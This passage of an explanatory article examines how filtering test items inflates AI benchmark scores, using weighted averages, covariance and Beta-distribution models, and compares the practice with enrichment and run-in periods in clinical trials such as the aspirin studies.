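# Input pre-selection and enrichment in AI capability claims

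## What it means to select test inputs

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, such as repair faulty software or answer graduate-level chemistry questions. Most such claims rest on a benchmark, which is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer or an outside tester runs the system on the set and reports the share it got right. That score can affect important decisions. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk.

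Pre-selection is any choice, by rule or by judgement, of which test items count toward a reported score. It matters most when the choice is related to whether the system succeeds. Medical researchers have long done a version of this on purpose. Some trials pick patients who are likely to respond (enrichment), and others give every patient the same treatment or placebo before randomization and then drop some of them (a run-in period).

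### From a pool of tasks to a percentage

Suppose a company builds an AI system that fixes software faults. To test it, the company gathers 1,000 fault reports that customers sent in over the past year. Each report is an item, meaning a single test question, task or input. The 1,000 reports are the pool, meaning all the items available for testing before the company filters any out.

Now a filter, whose criterion doesn't matter yet, keeps 400 of the 1,000 reports. These 400 are the kept items, and the other 600 are the excluded items. The retention rate, r, is the share of the pool that the filter keeps, here 400/1,000 = 0.4. The system fixes 320 of the 400 kept items, or 80%, and the company announces that its system "fixes 80% of software faults".

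The announcement covers more than the test did, although nobody has lied or miscounted. It is about software faults in general, or at least the faults that customers will report next year. These faults are the target population, meaning the real inputs or tasks that the claim is about. The 400 kept items may not be a fair sample of that population, even if the pool is. The test estimates P(solved | kept), the chance of success on an item that passed the filter, while the announcement is about P(solved), the overall chance of success. The two are equal only when passing the filter is unrelated to success.

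*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for a benchmark score to stand in for performance on unseen cases. The test data must be independent of the model, and the items must be independent random draws from one population, with enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. If items are filtered by something related to success, they are no longer random draws from that population. If the filter uses the tested system's own results, the test data is also no longer independent of the model. A larger sample would not help, because if the company filtered 10,000 reports down to 4,000, it would get a more precise estimate of the same wrong quantity.

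Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmark results are inferences, not direct measurements, because treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. The usual theory, mostly unstated, is that capability is average performance over a distribution of questions. Under that theory, filtering the questions does more than add noise, because it replaces the distribution with a different one.

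Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training or internal intervention that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It affects the score by changing how well the model does on a given item, whereas selection changes which items count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers who elicit poorly can badly misjudge a model. Elicitation and selection overlap when testers tune their prompts on the same items they later report, which the guidance ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

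### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something at least sometimes, while a rate claim is about how often it succeeds on a stated population of items.

If the grading was sound, the company's result fully supports the existence claim that the system can fix software faults, because it fixed 320 of them. This would be true even if an engineer had hand-picked the 400 easiest reports. The result gives much weaker support to a claim about the system's success rate on the whole pool. The system might fail on all 600 excluded reports or solve them all, so that rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, and the announcement includes nothing that would narrow the range.

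Existence claims can be as useful as claims about average performance. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it published on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000. One run can't yield a useful success rate, and Kapoor and colleagues write that a one-off success may show feasibility yet tell little about a typical attempt. But the single success was enough to justify a warning that app stores should prepare for agents submitting spam at scale, because that warning depends little on the average success rate.

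The same split appears in AI's work in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, describes the results so far as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. It adds that it is hard to tell how common such results are among problems of real interest, and it offers the problem set as something of a "denominator", which an existence claim lacks. The company's 320 also needs a denominator, which could be either 400 or 1,000.

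A narrower claim, that the system fixes 80% of the faults that passed the filter, would have been true but much less quotable. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across a wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. But questions similar to the company's 400 would also have passed the filter, so the wider error bars account for chance in the draw and not for the effect of the filter.

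### Where selection enters

The most innocent-looking way to select test inputs is to clean them. The company might discard fault reports that are too vague to reproduce, along with faults whose repair can't be confirmed automatically. But the problems that can be graded can differ in kind from those that can't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges this. It says the ideal would be a random sample of all unsolved mathematics problems, but the need for answers that a computer can check "introduces a bias", because the chosen problems tend to be concrete and may not require the fuzzier work of building theories.

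Another way to select inputs is to run a model over the pool and keep or drop items based on its results, which can raise or lower later scores. If the company tried an early version of its system on all 1,000 reports and kept mostly those where it produced a working repair, a high score for the finished version would be expected. Benchmark builders usually screen in the opposite direction, to keep their tests hard. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, started from 2,665 items and published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. When its builders used six of the models to select items and then scored the seventh, the selection lowered scores by 8 to 16%.

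People also do some of the selecting when they decide what to try and what to announce. An engineer at the company may submit only faults that look promising, or the company may test ten kinds of fault and publicize the best four. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI models as achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Tao's remark doesn't make the successes less real, but it means that in April 2026 nobody could calculate a success rate from them.

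A similar problem arises when a system can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and a score computed only on those inputs depends on coverage much as the company's 80% depends on r.

### Why readers seldom see the filter

Sometimes a paper reports its filtering only in an appendix. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a search for wrongly labelled test questions, discarded items whose most common answer was invalid or that all the ordinary language models answered identically. For one set of school mathematics questions, the appendix lists 21 discarded items out of 1,317, too few to change an average score much. But readers have to check the appendix to learn this, and the same kind of table could just as easily show that only 40% of items were kept.

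Other filters are applied earlier, when a dataset is built. GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of hard multiple-choice science questions. According to the same audit's appendix, a question was included only if two independent experts both answered it correctly. This is a sensible guard against bad questions, but it also removes sound questions that one of the experts happened to miss. A company that reports a GPQA Diamond score years later is relying on that selection, probably without mentioning it. Eriksson and colleagues found that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was created. They cite one finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains.

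The best evidence on how much goes unrecorded comes from Li (2026), *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, which audited ten popular benchmarks for predicting links in databases, recommending products and retrieving documents. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. One recommendation benchmark includes only some of the users who meet its stated rule. Another benchmark's excluded share can no longer be calculated because nobody still distributes the 2013 snapshot of a public database from which it was drawn. These percentages don't carry over to most claims about chatbots, which rest on exam-style tests, because the ten benchmarks are of a different kind and the unit counted varies among them. Exam-style tests may well have similarly poor records, though. If someone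 decided not to mention a failed attempt, it was probably never recorded.

### Problems that look similar

Contamination means that test questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data. It inflates performance on the leaked items but does not change which items are in the test. Test data that developers never see, such as the sequestered sets in a testing programme NIST announced in 2026, reduce that risk, but a secret test set can still be heavily filtered.

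Choosing the best of several outputs selects among attempts at an item and leaves every item in the denominator. In a tally from the GPT-5 period, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models on its FrontierMath problems and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. The total was 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. This is far more generous than scoring a single attempt, but the percentage is still out of all 290 problems.

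Internal validity is also distinct from applicability. A result has internal validity when it is correct for the items tested, which means the grading worked, the system didn't cheat, and the arithmetic was right. Applicability is whether a valid result holds for the people or tasks to which someone wants to apply it. (AI testers more often speak of external validity, which covers similar ground.) The company's 80% could be internally valid and still be a poor guide to next year's faults. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same result may strongly support a claim about new items made by the same rules while giving little support to a claim about open-ended professional work. Reynolds blames shared labels for much of the confusion. A benchmark contains "legal tasks", a law firm performs "legal tasks", and readers take the shared label as proof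 that the score transfers. The term "software faults" in the company's announcement misleads readers in the same way.

### When selection is harmless or necessary

If the company had chosen its 400 reports at random, the retention rate would still be 0.4, but the 80% would be a fair estimate for the whole pool, with a sampling error of a few percentage points. Selection distorts the result only if the filter favours items the system can solve or items it can't, so a low retention rate doesn't prove distortion.

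Some selection is good practice. A question with a wrong answer key, for example, should be removed because it measures nothing useful. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises testers to set aside most of their items, typically 70 to 80%, for tuning prompts and settings, and to report results only on the rest, which they have not looked at. If the split is random, this makes the score somewhat less precise but keeps the tuning from biasing it.

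Filtering can also undermine a claim about how often models succeed while leaving a claim about their ranking intact. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262, partly to remove questions that models could answer without really using the picture. Across 27 models, the average score fell by 20.3 points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). A buyer who only wants to know which model is better can therefore use either version, while someone who wants to know the success rate will get very different answers. *MMGist* argues that the lower scores are more accurate, because shortcuts and overly easy items had inflated scores on the raw pool. Whether that's right depends on the target population. Questions that need no picture don't belong in a test of how well models use visual information,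 but some of them probably belong in a test of how well models answer whatever users happen to ask.

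## How much a filter can raise a score

A weighted average gives the range of 32% to 92% for the software company's success rate on its whole pool. If we also know something about how the filter selected inputs, we can use similar arithmetic to calculate how much it distorted the score.

### The weighted average

A filter splits the pool into two parts, so the score on the pool is the average of the scores on the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

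pool score = r × (score on kept items) + (1 − r) × (score on excluded items)

For the company, r is 0.4 and the score on kept items is 0.8. If x is the unknown score on the excluded reports, the pool score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6x, or 0.32 + 0.6x. The pool score can therefore range from 32% (if x = 0) to 92% (if x = 1).

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of items that the filter removed. The audit that discarded 21 of 1,317 school mathematics questions could have shifted a score by at most 1.6 percentage points, while a filter that keeps a tenth of its pool leaves a range of 90 points. Only evidence about the excluded items, such as results on a random sample of them, can narrow the range.

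Rearranging the identity gives the inflation, meaning the score on kept items minus the pool score:

inflation = (1 − r) × (score on kept items − score on excluded items)

So a large inflation needs both a large excluded share and a large gap between the two parts. If the company's system would fix 70% of the excluded reports, the pool score is 74% and the announced 80% is only 6 points too high. If it would fix 20% of them, the pool score is 44% and the inflation is 36 points. (Medical researchers use the same kind of weighted average to recalculate a drug's relative risk when a run-in period has removed some patients.)

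### Why the link to success matters

The identity requires a score for the excluded items, which is usually unavailable. A second formula uses the filter's behaviour instead. AI systems often solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so let p be the chance that the system solves a given item on a fresh run. Let w be the chance that the filter keeps that item. Both vary from item to item, and E[ ] means the average over the pool.

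The expected pool score is E[p]. In the kept set, each item counts in proportion to its chance of getting in, so the expected score there is E[w × p] / E[w]. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

inflation = (E[w × p] − E[w] × E[p]) / E[w] = Cov(p, w) / E[w]

The covariance Cov(p, w) is positive when the filter tends to keep items the system can solve, negative when it tends to keep items the system fails, and zero when p and w have no linear association. E[w] is the expected retention rate, r.

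Suppose half the company's reports are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3), so the pool score is 60%. A filter keeps 60% of the easy reports and 20% of the hard ones, so r = 0.4. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, and the inflation is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15, or 15 points. Calculating the filtered score directly gives the same result, since three quarters of the kept reports are easy and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, or 75%.

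If the covariance is zero, the expected inflation is also zero, as when the company picks its 400 reports at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested the equivalent claim in simulations of medical prediction models. When the patients with known outcomes were selected at random, the only effect was lower statistical power, but estimates of accuracy could be biased if the selection depended on patients' recorded features.

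Language models' scores on random subsets of real benchmarks also predict their full scores well. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (*metabench*, 2024) drew 10,000 random subsets of each of several sizes from six benchmarks, then used a fitted curve to predict models' full scores from their subset scores. Even with 200 items or fewer, the median error was below 3 percentage points.

A filter can affect the success rate in two ways. It may change the mix of topics, for example by keeping more reports about crashes than about slow performance. Or it may favour, within each topic, the reports that the system being tested can fix. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) separates similar effects in systems that score and select candidates. A change in mix only reweights existing errors, whereas selection on extra information about outcomes creates a new bias among candidates with similar scores. For a benchmark,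 adjusting for topic can therefore undo the first distortion but not the second. A filter based on the system's own results typically produces both.

### Keeping what the system has already solved

The most direct link between filter and success is to run the system once on every item and keep the items it solves. The chance of being kept is then the chance of being solved, so w = p. The covariance of p with itself is its variance, and the formula becomes:

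inflation on a fresh run = Var(p) / E[p]

For a given average p (the system's chance of solving an item), the score on a fresh run of the selected items depends only on how much p varies across items. If p were 50% for every item, the screening run would select items by luck alone, and a fresh run would score 50% again. If the system always solved half the items and never solved the rest, the fresh run would score 100%.

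Most cases lie in between, and a convenient way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses it to represent benchmarks that mix easier and harder problems. The share of items that the system has chance p of solving is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average chance is a / (a + b). Raising a adds easy items and raising b adds hard ones. When both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with many items that the system almost always solves and many that it almost never does.

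Now keep only the items that the system solves in all of k screening runs. An item with chance p survives with probability p^k, if the runs are independent. Multiplying the curve by p^k turns p^(a−1) into p^(a+k−1), so the kept items follow a Beta(a + k, b) distribution. Their average is the expected score on fresh runs:

(a + k) / (a + b + k)

With a = b = 0.5, the true pool score is 0.5 / 1, or 50%. After one screening run the expected score is 1.5 / 2 = 75%, after two it is 2.5 / 3, or about 83%, and after ten it is above 95%. The system hasn't improved at any point. For a pool of 1,000 items and one screening run, the expected counts are:

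| Result of the screening run | Solved on a fresh run | Failed on a fresh run | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (500 items, kept) | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| Failed (500 items, excluded) | 125 | 375 | 25% |

If the tester reports the screening run as the result, the score is 100%, because only items the system solved on that run were kept. Of the 50 points of inflation, 25 come from luck on the screening run and disappear when the kept items are rerun. The other 25 remain because the kept items are easier for this system. Rerunning is good practice, but the new score is accurate only for the kept items, which are unrepresentative.

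The 75% depends heavily on the shape of the curve. All the pools below have a true score of 50%:

| How item difficulty is spread | Fresh score after one success | After two successes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 5): most items near 50% | 55% | 58% | 45% |
| Beta(1, 1): all chances equally common | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): U-shaped | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1): nearly all-or-nothing | 92% | 95% | 8% |

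Current models differ in how consistently they solve the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 11% of the tasks every time and 11% never, so it solved most tasks on some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 48% of the tasks every time.

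The standard errors published with those averages reflect how much success rates vary across tasks, so they give rough estimates of Var(p), about 0.12 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.18 for Opus 5. By the formula above, keeping only the tasks solved on one screening run would raise Qwen's expected score from 52% to about 74%, close to the Beta(0.5, 0.5) example, and Opus 5's from 66.5% to about 94%. Opus 5, the more consistent model, therefore gets closer to a perfect score, and a fresh run does less to reveal that its tasks were filtered.

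One can also calculate the effect without choosing a curve. Reliability researchers often report Pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The expected score after k screening successes is Pass^(k+1) divided by Pass^k.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on 467 long software workflow tasks. For the strongest models, the share of tasks solved on all five runs was 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate. If a filter kept only the tasks such a model solved in one screening run, the model would score above 90% on them in a rerun, because it solves almost all of those tasks again. For GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, the gap was 26.3 points, so luck would play a much larger part in which tasks the filter kept.

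### Keeping what the system failed

Screening on failure lowers the expected score. If a tester keeps only the items that the system failed on one run, then w = 1 − p, and the expected score on a fresh run is a / (a + b + 1). With Beta(0.5, 0.5), this is 0.5 / 2, or 25%.

Testing a change only on past failures can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the company collects the reports its system failed last month, rewrites the prompt, and fixes 40% of them. The score on these reports has risen from 0% to 40%, but the old prompt would be expected to fix 25% on a second try. Only the remaining 15 points can be credited to the new prompt. The rest is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. The company can easily check for it by rerunning the old prompt on the same reports.

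By the same rough calculation, Qwen3.8-27B would solve about 28% of its failed business tasks on a second attempt, and Opus 5 would solve about 12%. A jump from 0% to 20% on those tasks would therefore be unremarkable for Qwen3.8-27B but would probably be an improvement for Opus 5.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took recorded results for five AI agents on professional tasks and ran 50 of the tasks five more times per agent. Recorded passes tended to do worse on the reruns, and recorded failures tended to do better. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average change across all tasks was 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. An unfiltered average can therefore look stable even when the average for a set chosen from only the passes or only the failures would shift noticeably. In a larger batch of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at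 least once in five runs, but only 12 of those in all five.

A filter can screen on a measurement other than the system's own success. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied a replica of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs. Image classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on the replica than on the original. The replica's builders had tried to match the two sets on how often human annotators accepted an image's label, using about ten annotators per image.

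The measured acceptance rates were noisy, and the replica's candidate images were probably worse on average than the originals. A high rate was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a replica candidate than for an original image. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 annotators per image, the average rate was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the replica. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

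The problem is like flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The recorded flips of these coins look identical to those of two-headed coins, so telling them apart requires flipping them again.

Picking the best of several models also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split the tasks of 14 benchmarks at random, ranked models on one half and rescored the winner on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.38 points on average. Testing the winner on new tasks removes this bias, because the claim is about the chosen model and the new tasks were not used to choose it. When items are selected instead, rerunning them removes only the inflation due to luck, and a claim about the whole pool still needs results from the rest of it.

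### Comparing two systems

A filter can also make one of two equally good systems look clearly better on a leaderboard. Suppose systems A and B each solve 50% of the pool, and each system's chances of solving the items follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, but A's chance on an item is unrelated to B's. If a tester keeps only the items that A solved on one run, A scores 75% on a fresh run and B scores 50%. If the tester instead keeps only the items that A failed, A scores 25% and B still scores 50%.

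In general, the filter inflates B's score by Cov(p for B, p for A) / E[p for A]. If the two sets of chances have a correlation of 0.6, B's score rises to 65% and A's false lead shrinks to 10 points. If exactly the same items are easy for A and B, both score 75%. The comparison is then fair, but both scores are still too high.

Benchmark designers who want hard tests often run a panel of models on the candidate items and drop those that too many models solve. Li proved that counting a panel member's own answers in this filter can never raise its score on the kept items, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. A member's answer affects whether an item is kept only when the other members' results put the item right at the threshold. In that case, the item is kept if the member failed it and dropped if the member solved it.

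The penalty depends mostly on the panel's size. In Li's simulations with archived results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a member of an eight-model panel lost about 4 points, while a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.4. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored members on their answers to a reworded version of the same tasks, which had played no part in the vote, so luck in one set of answers can't fully explain the penalty.

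An older experiment suggests that filtering against one model also lowers the rank of related models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets against each of 18 models in turn. The order of the models changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model built on the same base as the filtering model typically fell several places and never rose. But the strongest filtering models also pushed scores on two of the datasets down to just above guessing, where small random differences can change the ranking, so not all of the instability is evidence of unfair selection.

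If nobody has tested the removed items, a ranking on the kept items may not hold for the full pool. The difference between two systems' scores on the full pool is a weighted average of their differences on the kept and removed items, just as a single score is a weighted average over both groups. If A leads by 10 points on the company's 400 kept reports, B still ranks first on the full pool if it leads by more than about 6.7 points on the other 600, since 0.4 × 10 ≈ 0.6 × 6.7. Li points out that once a filter has removed more than half the pool, even a 100-point lead on the kept items can't rule out a reversal.

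That is the worst case, and reversals seem to be much rarer in practice. Li restored the excluded entries to a benchmark in which models predict missing links between word meanings. On average, 63% of the candidate answers for each question had been excluded. Only one of 15 pairs of models clearly changed order, and that reversal disappeared when Li adjusted for how rare the restored entries were. This is a single, unusual benchmark, but the result fits the stable ranking in *MMGist*.

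### What the calculations assume

The screening formulas treat each run as an independent draw with the same chance p. This assumption fits AI systems poorly because many of their errors are systematic. Jo and Wilson note that performance shifts with wording, settings and context, and that a benchmark usually gives each question just one hand-written phrasing. A screening run may therefore keep questions whose phrasing happens to suit the system. Reruns with the same phrasing would repeat the success, but users who ask in their own words might not see it. In that case, even the fresh-run score overstates how well the system performs in real use.

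The Beta curve is a bigger assumption. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied success rates on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts meant to get past models' safeguards. Curves of this general kind fitted well only with an added parameter for the highest chance of success any item can have, which was often as low as 1% or 10%. With such a ceiling, the expected score after screening is the ceiling times (a + k) / (a + b + k). If no item's chance of success is above 10%, no amount of screening can raise the expected score on a fresh run above 10%, although the selected items would still score 100% on the screening run.

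The ceiling is also hard to estimate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that statisticians know of no best unbiased estimator for it. The figures of 75%, 83% and 25% are therefore only examples of a plausible size.

Several results don't depend on the curve. The weighted average and the 32% to 92% range require only correct counts. The formula Var(p) / E[p] requires independent runs but holds for any distribution of p. Since a variance can't be negative, screening on success never lowers the expected score on a fresh run, and screening on failure never raises it. A tester who has run the whole pool twice can estimate the inflated score without estimating a variance, by taking the share of first-run successes that succeed again.

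## Enrichment and run-in designs in clinical trials

Medical researchers also select for likely success, usually deliberately and openly. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo (a dummy pill). With enough patients, the two groups differ on average only in their treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the drug. Researchers use enrichment and run-in periods before the random assignment to select which patients will be included in it.

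Trial designers filter patients mainly to gain statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect. Patients who can't respond to a drug, or who don't take it, dilute its average effect, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. If only a quarter of patients can benefit, the drug's average effect in everyone with the disease is a quarter as large, so a trial of everyone needs 16 times as many patients as a trial of that quarter alone. If the other three quarters get half the benefit, a trial of everyone needs 2.6 times as many.

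### Three kinds of enrichment

Those ratios come from *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies planning trials. It defines enrichment as "the prospective use of any patient characteristic to select a study population" in which an effect, if there is one, is easier to detect than among unselected patients. "Prospective" means that the investigators almost always fix the selection rule before the trial starts. The FDA divides enrichment into three kinds.

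Strategies to reduce variability remove differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug. For its trials of blood pressure drugs in the late 1960s, for example, the US Veterans Administration wanted patients who would take their tablets. Before randomization, it gave candidates placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce, and admitted only those whose urine glowed at two visits in a row.

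Prognostic enrichment selects patients at high risk of the event the drug is meant to prevent. CONSENSUS, a trial of the heart drug enalapril, enrolled people with very severe heart failure, and 44% of its placebo group died within six months. Enalapril cut mortality by 40%, and 253 patients were enough to show it, while later trials in milder heart failure needed 2,000 to 4,000. In theory, this selection changes only the absolute effect. A fall in mortality from 10% to 5% is the same relative effect as a fall from 1% to 0.5%, but it prevents ten times as many deaths per patient treated. But enalapril's relative effect was also larger in the sicker patients, so severity partly predicted response.

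Predictive enrichment means enrolling patients who are more likely to respond to the drug itself. Trastuzumab blocks a receptor called HER2, which about 25% of breast cancers produce in excess. The main trials in advanced disease enrolled only women with such tumours, and the drug extended median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been under two months in an unselected group. Trastuzumab can also damage the heart, so a gain that small might not have justified approval.

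Of the three, predictive enrichment is the closest to keeping only the test items that an AI system can solve. But a laboratory can test a tumour for HER2 before anyone prescribes trastuzumab, so doctors can apply the trial's filter to their own patients. If the software company could tell, before running its system, which fault reports would pass its filter, its customers could sort their own reports the same way, and the 80% would be useful to them.

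### What the FDA asks about everyone else

The FDA considers the conclusions of an enriched trial generally valid for the patients it studied. Its main concern is whether those conclusions apply to other patients. The agency asks companies to consider whether doctors could use the same strategy to identify the patients who should get the drug, and whether the drug might help a broader group than the trial enrolled.

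Data on "marker-negative" patients, those who lack the feature used for selection, help answer the second question. The FDA encourages companies to include some of these patients in most trials that use predictive enrichment, unless earlier studies or a strong biological reason show that they won't respond. There are usually too few of them to settle whether the drug works in this group, but enough to give at least a rough estimate. Such data matter more when the marker-negative group is large, when the drug has serious side effects, and when patients can't feel whether it is working. If only 10% of patients carry the marker and doctors treat everyone, harm to the other 90% could outweigh the benefit.

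The evidence on marker-negative patients can be very thin. Vemurafenib is a melanoma drug that targets tumours with a particular mutation. In an early study, 11 of 16 treated patients with the mutation responded, compared with none of five without it. The main trial then enrolled 675 patients, all with the mutation. Zero responses in five patients is weak evidence, because a drug that worked in 40% of such patients would still fail in all five about 8% of the time. The case for excluding patients without the mutation rested mainly on the drug's mechanism. AI testers rarely have a comparable explanation for why a model fails on one item and solves another.

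The FDA wants product labelling to describe how the trial selected its patients, note the groups it didn't study, and avoid overstating the chance or size of a response. If only half of the screened patients passed the entry test, the trial report should give that figure and evaluate what it means for the response rate in the overall population.

The FDA, however, doesn't treat enrichment as a defect. It points out that a conventional trial of unselected patients also leads doctors to treat many people who won't benefit, and that such a trial recruits enough patients to detect an average effect despite the non-responders. The agency argues that a drug that works in an enriched trial should be available even if nobody can yet identify the responders precisely.

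### Removing patients who skip their pills

Trials with a run-in period select patients by their observed behavior rather than by a test result such as HER2 status. *Pre-randomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases* (Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues) examined 262 reports of long-term drug trials published in four leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016. About 18% described a run-in, and in the typical trial with one, 77% of the patients who started it went on to randomization. Across all randomized trials, the share with a run-in is closer to 5%, according to *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2026).

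*Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) explains how different run-ins affect a trial's results. One of its main examples is the Physicians' Health Study, which tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in male American doctors. In pilot studies, about 20% of participants stopped following the regimen in the first six months, but only 1 to 2% a year did so after that. The investigators therefore had everyone take both aspirin and a dummy pill during an 18-week run-in, then excluded 33% of the doctors for poor adherence (not taking the pills as instructed). The rest reported 90% adherence over the next five years.

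Among these doctors, the aspirin group had heart attacks at 56% of the placebo group's rate (a relative risk of 0.56). Preventing one heart attack required 541 doctors to take aspirin for a year (the number needed to treat).

To see what the run-in contributed, Pablos-Méndez and colleagues imagined that the trial had randomized everyone and that the excluded doctors had gained nothing from aspirin. A doctor who gains nothing has a relative risk of 1. With r as the share of doctors the run-in kept, the revised figures are:

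revised relative risk = (observed relative risk × r) + (1 − r)

revised number needed to treat = observed number needed to treat / r

With r = 0.67, the relative risk becomes 0.56 × 0.67 + 0.33 = 0.71, and the number needed to treat becomes 541 / 0.67 = 807. The relative risk here is the same weighted average as for a filtered benchmark, with an assumed value for the excluded part.

The assumed value is pessimistic. If the excluded doctors had taken half their pills and got a proportional benefit, the relative risk would be 0.64. A trial of the cholesterol drug lovastatin kept its poor adherers, and its results were far from the worst case. *Randomized controlled trials*, an analysis of who fails run-ins, reports that cholesterol fell 17.8% less in patients who would have failed an adherence test than in the others, and that keeping them lowered the drug's overall measured effect by only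 5.2%. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* likewise found no significant difference in drugs' effects on non-fatal heart attacks between trials with run-ins and matched trials without them.

The formulas also assume that the excluded doctors had the same underlying risk of a heart attack as the rest. This assumption is doubtful because researchers have found that adherence is linked to outcome even among patients taking a placebo. For the same reason, the FDA does not accept analyses that drop poor adherers after randomization. Dropping them beforehand is acceptable because it changes both groups in the same way.

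Even if the 0.56 is right for patients who take their pills, doctors are poor at predicting who those patients will be. They can tell whether a trial of men over 50 applies to a patient, but not whether the patient will take the pills for the next 18 weeks. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues regard excluding patients for poor adherence as qualitatively different from excluding them by age or sex, because the information needed to apply it doesn't exist yet when the doctor writes the prescription.

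Writers on run-ins often contrast the American study with a British one that had no run-in, *Randomised trial of prophylactic daily aspirin in British male doctors* (Peto, Gray and colleagues, 1988). Adherence among the British doctors was 70%, and the relative risk of a heart attack was 0.97, practically no effect. The run-in can explain only part of the difference between the two results. Even if the excluded American doctors would have gained nothing from aspirin, the run-in moved the relative risk only from 0.71 to 0.56, a little over a third of the gap between the trials. The British trial also used 500 mg of aspirin every day, about three times the American study's average daily dose (325 mg every other day). It had 5,139 participants against the American study's 22,071, so its estimate was much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.24.

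The statistical power gained from a run-in depends on the size of the treatment effect. Collister and colleagues cite calculations for the Physicians' Health Study that assume the excluded doctors had joined the trial but taken no pills. If aspirin's true relative risk were 0.60, the study would have had a 96% chance of detecting the effect, against 98% with the run-in. For a smaller effect, with a relative risk of 0.70, the chance without the run-in fell to 79%. The loss of power can be much greater when many patients drop out. In ASCEND, a large trial run by post, more than 40% of the eligible people who entered the placebo run-in were not randomized, mostly because they were unwilling to continue or stopped returning questionnaires. Its investigators write in *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* that randomizing them immediately would have led to a "catastrophic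 loss of statistical power".

### Removing patients who improve on a placebo

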